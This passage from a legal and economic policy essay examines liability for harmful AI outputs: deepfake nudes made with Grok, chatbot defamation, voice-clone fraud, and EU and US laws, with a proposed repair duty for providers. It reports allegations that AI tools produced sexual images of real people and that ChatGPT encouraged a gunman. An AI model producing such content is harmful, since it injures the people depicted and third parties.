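The Arkansas law is closer to the EU's because it depends on whether the developer had reasonable safeguards. Victims have also gone to court there. Two families sued xAI in July over sexual images that they say Grok made of their daughters, who are under 15. A British MP has sued the company over fabricated images of her being drugged. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses from these and other lawsuits, according to the state's memorandum, so it already has a considerable incentive to improve Grok.

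Authorities can also use older laws against tools that exist only to nudify photos. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 such websites in August 2024 for unfair business practices. By mid-2025, ten of the sites had closed or become unavailable in California. The city achieved this without a special ban on such tools, which weakens the case for a ban where courts can reach the operators. This approach doesn't help with a general chatbot, because the company can plausibly say that it opposes the misuse.

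### Reports that lead to changes in the tool

The EU has built something like a removal request into its ban on tools. Recital 12 lists "notice and action mechanisms" among the possible safeguards, and a provider of a general tool must be able to correct reported misuse. A host that receives a valid request deletes a file, whereas a provider has to find out how the image got past its filters and fix the gap. That can prevent further fakes of the same woman or of other people. The provider could also close the account of a user who keeps making fakes of her, and refuse further edits of her photographs.

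For that to work, she has to know which service made the image. An invisible watermark could identify it, if the service adds one and offers a public way to check for it. The EU Regulation sets no deadline for the correction and doesn't oblige the provider to answer her. But a report the provider ignored would be useful evidence for a regulator, because failing to correct reported misuse is part of the breach.

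California has extended notice to the companies that serve nudify operators. Under a law that took effect in January 2026, a business that provides a service a deepfake pornography site needs to keep running, such as hosting or payments, is presumed to be breaking the law if it continues for 30 days after receiving evidence of what the site does. The supplier doesn't have to monitor all its customers, and a victim who can't find the operator can notify the supplier instead.

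Minnesota's law has no notice step. A company that fixes a fault within an hour of a victim's report faces the same maximum penalty as one that ignores her, although a judge could consider the company's response when setting the amount.

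## Which lessons apply to other AI outputs

Lawmakers can deal with a harmful AI output by holding someone responsible afterwards or by requiring precautions beforehand. A lawsuit against the company behind the tool does some of both, because it comes after a particular output but puts the cost on a company that might have prevented it. Economists have compared liability with regulation for decades, mostly for car accidents and pollution. Their work suggests asking who can prevent the harm most cheaply, who knows the facts, who can pay, and whether anyone can undo it.

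### Who can prevent, know, pay and repair

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that courts should put the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, a party known as the "cheapest cost avoider". The man who makes a fake nude could avoid the harm at no cost by not making it. If the law can't reach or deter him, the next cheapest avoider is usually the company that runs the image generator, because one filter covers all its users, while a host has to check what every user uploads, whichever tool made it. The woman can only keep photographs of herself off the internet, which means giving up much of an ordinary social life and fails as soon as a friend posts one.

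*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) cites several studies that found AI developers to be the cheapest avoiders in general. That is less convincing for downloadable models, because their developers lose control at release. The proposed class action against xAI over Grok makes a similar argument about cost. According to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*, the complaint alleges that Google and OpenAI filter sexual material out of their training data, that xAI doesn't, and that Grok could not have made the images if xAI had. The last claim is too strong, since models trained on filtered data still produce some nudity, but the fact that competitors already filter is good evidence that xAI could have afforded to.

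Knowledge is more evenly divided between victims and providers. *Liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008) explains that lawsuits make use of what victims know, so they work well when victims notice the harm themselves, while regulation works better when the state must work to find it. The woman in the image knows that she did not consent, which no filter can detect, but she may not know that the image exists. The provider knows what the user typed, which account he used and how often its filters fail.

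Many offenders can't pay damages, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. A teenager who owes damages to 20 classmates is a clear example. Shavell's list of remedies includes safety regulation, criminal law and liability for someone who has some control over the offender, such as a provider that can close the offender's account. But xAI is also trying to make users pay. In July 2026 it sued a South Carolina man whom it accuses of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, points out that xAI was also defending suits that blame the company for what Grok makes. Suing users may deter some of them, but few private individuals could pay for the harm.

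In Shavell's basic model, a company spends *x* on precautions, which leave a probability *p*(*x*) of a harm worth *h*, and society does best when *x* + *p*(*x*)*h* is as small as possible. Under strict liability, the company pays for every harm it causes, so its own costs equal that sum and it chooses the best level of care. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the courts require. A company that meets that standard has no reason to count the remaining harm, however large its business grows. For general tools, the EU's ban on AI systems that make intimate images resembles a negligence rule, because it depends on whether the safeguards were adequate. Minnesota's ban is closer to strict liability.

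Both rules weaken if victims rarely sue. Suppose an image service lets through 100 fakes a year, each causing $50,000 of harm, and a better filter costing $2 million a year would stop 90 of them. If every victim sued and won, the filter would save the company $4.5 million, so the company would buy it. If only one in ten did, the filter would save $450,000, and the company would do without it. Shavell's solution is to divide the damages by the chance of paying them, which here gives $500,000 per fake, ten times the harm and equal to Minnesota's maximum penalty. With triple damages, which Minnesota lets victims seek, the filter would save only $1.35 million, less than it costs. But a tenfold penalty would be excessive where victims can easily trace the outputs to the company, as with Grok's public replies on X.

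Money also can't repair every harm. FindLaw notes that potential offenders take too little care if compensation wouldn't fully make up for the harm to the victim. A bank can return stolen money in full, but a court can't make a woman's colleagues forget a picture. The *Class Action Complaint* (2026) against xAI alleges that the images "can never be erased". The case for requiring precautions is therefore stronger when the harm is harder to repair.

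### Where removal on request would work

A removal duty works best when a reviewer can recognise the harm by looking at the output, an identifiable victim can complain, and a host holds the output and can delete it. Intimate images meet these conditions better than most AI outputs, although even they don't meet the last one when the user keeps the picture to himself.

| Output | Harm visible in the output | Victim who can complain | Host that can delete it |
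|---|---|---|---|
| Fake intimate image | Mostly; nudity is visible, lack of consent isn't | Yes, if she learns of it | Yes, once someone posts it |
| Downloadable model of one real person | Usually, from its name or samples | Yes, if she learns of it | Yes, on a model-sharing site |
| Chatbot's false statement about someone | No; a reviewer has to check the facts | Yes, if someone tells the person | Rarely; each user gets a separate answer |
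| Copied work | Yes, by comparison with the original | Yes, the copyright owner | Yes, once someone posts it |
| Cloned voice used in fraud | No; it sounds like an ordinary call | Usually only after paying | No for a call; yes for an advertisement |
| Dangerous technical instructions | Sometimes; textbooks contain similar facts | Nobody, until someone is hurt | Rarely; they go straight to the user |

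Takedown fails for chatbot answers as it does for regenerated images, because deleting one answer doesn't stop the model from writing another. In January 2026, two related publishing companies in Munich found that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, linked them to scams. Google's search box had suggested the German word for "scam" after a publisher's name. According to LG München I (2026), the regional court that heard the case, the publishers emailed a complaint on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they used. They said a similar text appeared on 10 February. Two weeks later, Google asked for more information.

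Removal suits copied works best, because an owner can compare the copy with the original, and a fingerprint of the original will often find further copies. Removal fails when a chatbot reproduces pages of a novel in a private conversation, because the owner never sees the copy and has no web address to report. Judged by the four questions, this failure is less worrying than it is for intimate images. The author's loss is mostly financial, and the company is easy to identify and can usually pay, so a lawsuit afterwards can repair much of the damage.

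A scammer who imitates a daughter's voice on the phone harms both the parent who sends money and the daughter, who may never hear the call. Phone companies don't keep a copy of the call that they could delete, and the fraud is over in minutes. Banks that delay unusual transfers and voice-cloning services that require proof of the speaker's consent may be able to prevent this fraud at the lowest cost. Fraudulent advertisements are different, because a platform stores them and can take them down when the person imitated complains.

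Dangerous technical instructions fail all three conditions. They may harm no one for months and then harm perhaps thousands of people, more than the offender could compensate. Shavell's earlier paper, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), concluded that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment call for direct regulation. Lawsuits after a disaster still raise the question of what a company could have foreseen. In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI responds, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting.

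### Whether Section 230 covers what a model writes

Section 230's immunity covers only information from "another information content provider", and the statute defines a provider as anyone even partly responsible for creating or developing the information. Chris Cox, a former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, agrees that this leaves a chatbot's own output unprotected, according to Reason magazine.

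The best argument for immunity is that a model only remixes text and pictures that other people made. An article in the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, counters that if a false claim did not exist until a chatbot produced it, nobody else can have supplied it. It cites law professor Eugene Volokh, who notes that people build their sentences from words they have encountered before and are still liable for defamation.

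On 24 March 2026, a federal judge in California reached different results in two cases about fraudulent investment advertisements on Facebook. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors alleged that scammers had used Meta's AI tool to write and illustrate their advertisements. The judge refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He accepted that the tool wouldn't have produced the text without the scammers' input, but reasoned that the language "is still the creation of Meta". He dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, in which the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had promoted advertisements the scammers had made. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, describes both rulings.

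The reasoning in *Bouck* supports the argument open to the plaintiffs suing xAI, that Grok and not its user created the fabricated body. But the judge decided only that the investors' allegations, if true, would defeat the defence. In June he dismissed the case on other grounds. A federal statute bars class actions for securities fraud under state law, and he reasoned that the investors' claim was really about securities fraud if Meta had made the false statements that led them to buy shares. That statute would not bar a woman from suing over a fake nude.

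Meta also argued that it did not know the advertisements were fraudulent, because software had reviewed them. The judge would not let a company that chose automated review claim ignorance. Goldman, a law professor, thinks the judge dealt too quickly with the difficult question of when a company "knows" what its software has processed. AI providers face the same question about every prompt and image that only a filter has checked.

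AI companies themselves seem unsure that Section 230 gives them immunity. Fortune (2025) reported that Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, did not raise Section 230 as a defense when a bereaved family sued it. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026), a law firm's summary of an article by two of its lawyers, finds courts more reluctant to apply the protection at the start of a case. Senator Josh Hawley proposed in 2023 to settle the matter by explicitly excluding generative AI from Section 230.

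In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, also weakened the protection for ordinary hosts by ruling that Section 230 is a defence to liability, not an immunity from being sued. Masnick argues in one of Techdirt's *Section 230 stories* that the law's main value was ending weak cases early. A small forum might now be unable to afford the legal costs of a case it would win.

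The change also matters for the class action over Grok. In late September a judge declined to pause that case or move it to Texas, so it remains in the Ninth Circuit, as Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports. In a similar suit by a woman in New York, a judge refused to halt the transfer to Texas, where a different appeals court sets the precedents, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026).

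### Defamation and product-liability cases

Even when an AI company has no immunity, a plaintiff still has to prove an ordinary legal wrong. Radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI because ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 because the journalist had not believed the answer, OpenAI warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong, and Walters could not show that the company had been careless. Warnings help much less with images, since a fake nude does harm even when labelled. The activist Robby Starbuck has got further with a suit over false statements by Google's AI. Google failed to have it dismissed in July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

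The Munich court was much stricter with Google. On 28 May it ruled that the overviews were Google's own statements, because Google had put them in its own words and none of the linked pages connected the publishers with the disreputable companies. Google therefore could not rely on the protection that EU law gives hosts until they receive notice. The court did not consider this unfair, since Google could compare an overview with the pages behind it. It also noted that the publishers would otherwise have nobody to sue, as the owners of the linked pages had never made the claims. Its injunction forbids Google from repeating listed claims about the publishers as the two overviews presented them, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary and the theory of liability new.

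Google is appealing, and other courts may disagree. Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI search results, because users understand them as summaries of other people's pages. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's comparison, describes the Berlin approach as more realistic and raises the concern that the Munich one would encourage providers to restrict too much. The cases involved different claims, so both rulings could stand. The Munich reasoning fits Grok's images in that no source photograph contains the fabricated body. It fits less well in that a user asked for the image, so the victim has someone else to sue if that user can be found.

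Product liability depends on whether the tool was unsafe, not on whether the company said something wrong. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue such claims against Character.AI over her 14-year-old son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas its chatbots expressed. That distinction would help a woman whose complaint is that a tool lacked filters. Character.AI has since settled, so no appeals court will review the ruling. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) compares the wave of such cases with the litigation that reshaped social media. Governments are now suing too. On 14 October, eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI, with many claims similar to those Meta had settled in August. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling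 Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts five more suits by private plaintiffs that week.

### What the EU's product rules change

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must bring into national law by 9 December 2026, covers products that companies put on the market after that date. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. People who aren't customers can also claim, which matters because the women shown in fake nudes usually aren't customers.

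Several of the changes would help her. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the maker refuses or if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. Judges must consider foreseeable uses and legal safety requirements when deciding whether a product is defective, so a breach of the new EU ban should strengthen her case. A maker also can't reduce its liability by showing that a third party, such as the user, contributed to the damage.

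The Directive, though, covers psychological harm only if it is medically recognised, and it doesn't cover humiliation, loss of privacy or damage to reputation alone. A woman could claim for diagnosed depression, but probably not for a job offer she lost because of the picture. The publishers in Munich would get nothing under the Directive. Free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, as are most hobbyists who share a model. A claimant also has to show which tool made the image.

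The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but later withdrew it. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) interprets both directives as responses to victims' disadvantages in getting evidence about AI systems. Anyone whose damage falls outside the product rules has to rely on national law and on whatever evidence that country's courts will make a company hand over.

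### The case against each approach

Upstream duties can lead companies to refuse too much. Shavell explains that companies may take excessive care when they can't predict how a court will judge them, and current filters are certain to make some errors. Companies also have little reason to consider the losses of people they wrongly refuse. A woman harmed by a missed fake may sue, but someone who can't edit a beach photograph will just go elsewhere. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) raises the possibility that companies will withdraw services altogether. Google could switch off AI Overviews in Germany, but a chatbot company has no service without generated answers and might leave the country.

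Fixed costs are hardest on small developers. A testing programme that costs $2 million a year adds almost nothing to the price of an image at a company that generates billions of them, but it adds $200 per customer at a start-up with 10,000 customers. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* accepts that liability creates barriers to entry, but cites scholars who expect natural monopolies in AI anyway. That may be true of the largest models, but it is a weak argument for image tools, where many small developers adapt open models for ordinary uses.

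Critics also object that lawmakers can't write good rules in advance. Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, wanted to regulate AI mainly through liability, divided between developers and deployers according to whether the harm comes from inside or outside the system. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* similarly argues that no list of risks can cover harms that appear only when people use a system. A rule can be broad even when the risk is known, as Minnesota's law is. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), which has little sympathy for xAI, complains that lawmakers did not tailor that law narrowly to nudify apps.

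The argument about unpredictable harms is good for AI in general but weak for fake nudes. People have been making them with AI since 2017, so a provider can know that someone will ask its photo editor for one. The cause is also not clearly inside or outside the model, since the harm depends on both the model's ability to draw the body and the user's intention to humiliate.

Downstream liability depends on victims finding the image, a lawyer and the offender, who is often anonymous. Shavell cites estimates that lawyers, courts and the parties' time cost a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives, so someone with a small provable loss may never sue, even where a cheap precaution would have prevented the harm. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) reviews arguments that some harms stay hidden for a long time, and that developers are easier to regulate while they are building a system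 than after it has spread. Requesting removal costs a victim less than suing, but she still has to find the image, and often most of the viewing has happened by the time she sends the notice.

For hosted image services, the case for filtering outputs outweighs the case against it, because a mistaken refusal does far less harm than a fake nude. The case for filtering is weaker for defamation, because a filter that blocked every unflattering statement would suppress a great deal of true information, and a correction can repair some of the damage.

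### Designs that combine the two

Lawmakers can combine regulation with liability. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that using both generally works better than using either alone, because regulators don't know every company's risk, and offenders may escape lawsuits or be unable to pay. A law could require every hosted image service to check uploads and generated images, and let victims sue over the fakes that still get through. The required checks would apply even to a nudify company with no assets, and the threat of lawsuits would give a company like xAI a reason to do more than the minimum. Because lawsuits would also discourage harm, the minimum could stay modest enough for a small developer to meet.

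A company that met the minimum could also get a cap on damages, which it would lose if it ignored a report. This resembles the copyright bargain, except that the company would have to repair the fault that produced the image, which the EU's ban already expects but without a deadline. After a report from a woman whose photograph a service has turned into a fake nude, a repair duty might work like this:

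1. The provider checks its logs, or a watermark if the picture has one, to confirm that its service made the image.
2. Within 48 hours it blocks further edits of her photograph, suspends the account pending review and keeps the records for the police.
3. Its engineers find out which safeguard failed and reproduce the failure with a photograph of a consenting volunteer.
4. They fix the safeguard and repeat the test.
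5. They add the case to the tests that every later version must pass, and tell the woman and the regulator the result.

The fourth step gives a regulator something to check. If 300 repeated attempts produce no prohibited image, the failure rate for that kind of request is below 1% with 95% confidence. A rate just under 1% would still be too high to stop a persistent abuser. Three thousand clean attempts would lower the bound to 0.1%, and a provider could run them in an afternoon at a few seconds per picture.

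The Munich case suggests how a repair duty could work for text. Google's overview eventually changed, and the new version warned searchers not to confuse the publisher with a disreputable company. The duty would also require Google to test differently worded searches, because the same false claim can return in new words. The court was willing to consider that a duty to check might begin only with notice, but it would not limit the duty to obvious violations. Grünecker thinks this may matter more to search engines than whose words they are. Providers might suppress any statement that someone dislikes, including true reports of a politician's scandal. To limit that risk, a provider should have to correct only what its sources don't support, and record its reasons for each change.

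A repair duty for open-weight models could do little about existing copies, but the websites that share models have a simpler job. A model built to imitate one woman is a file with a host and an identifiable victim, so removal on request suits it well. Once the website deletes the model, anyone who hasn't already saved it can no longer download it there to make new pictures.

Rules for voice cloning could require services to obtain proof of the speaker's consent and to disable a voice when a bank or the police report fraud. For dangerous instructions, the first report would have to come from someone other than a victim, such as a researcher who finds the fault in testing. Providers would need to accept those reports privately, because a public description of the fault could help other people exploit it before it is repaired.
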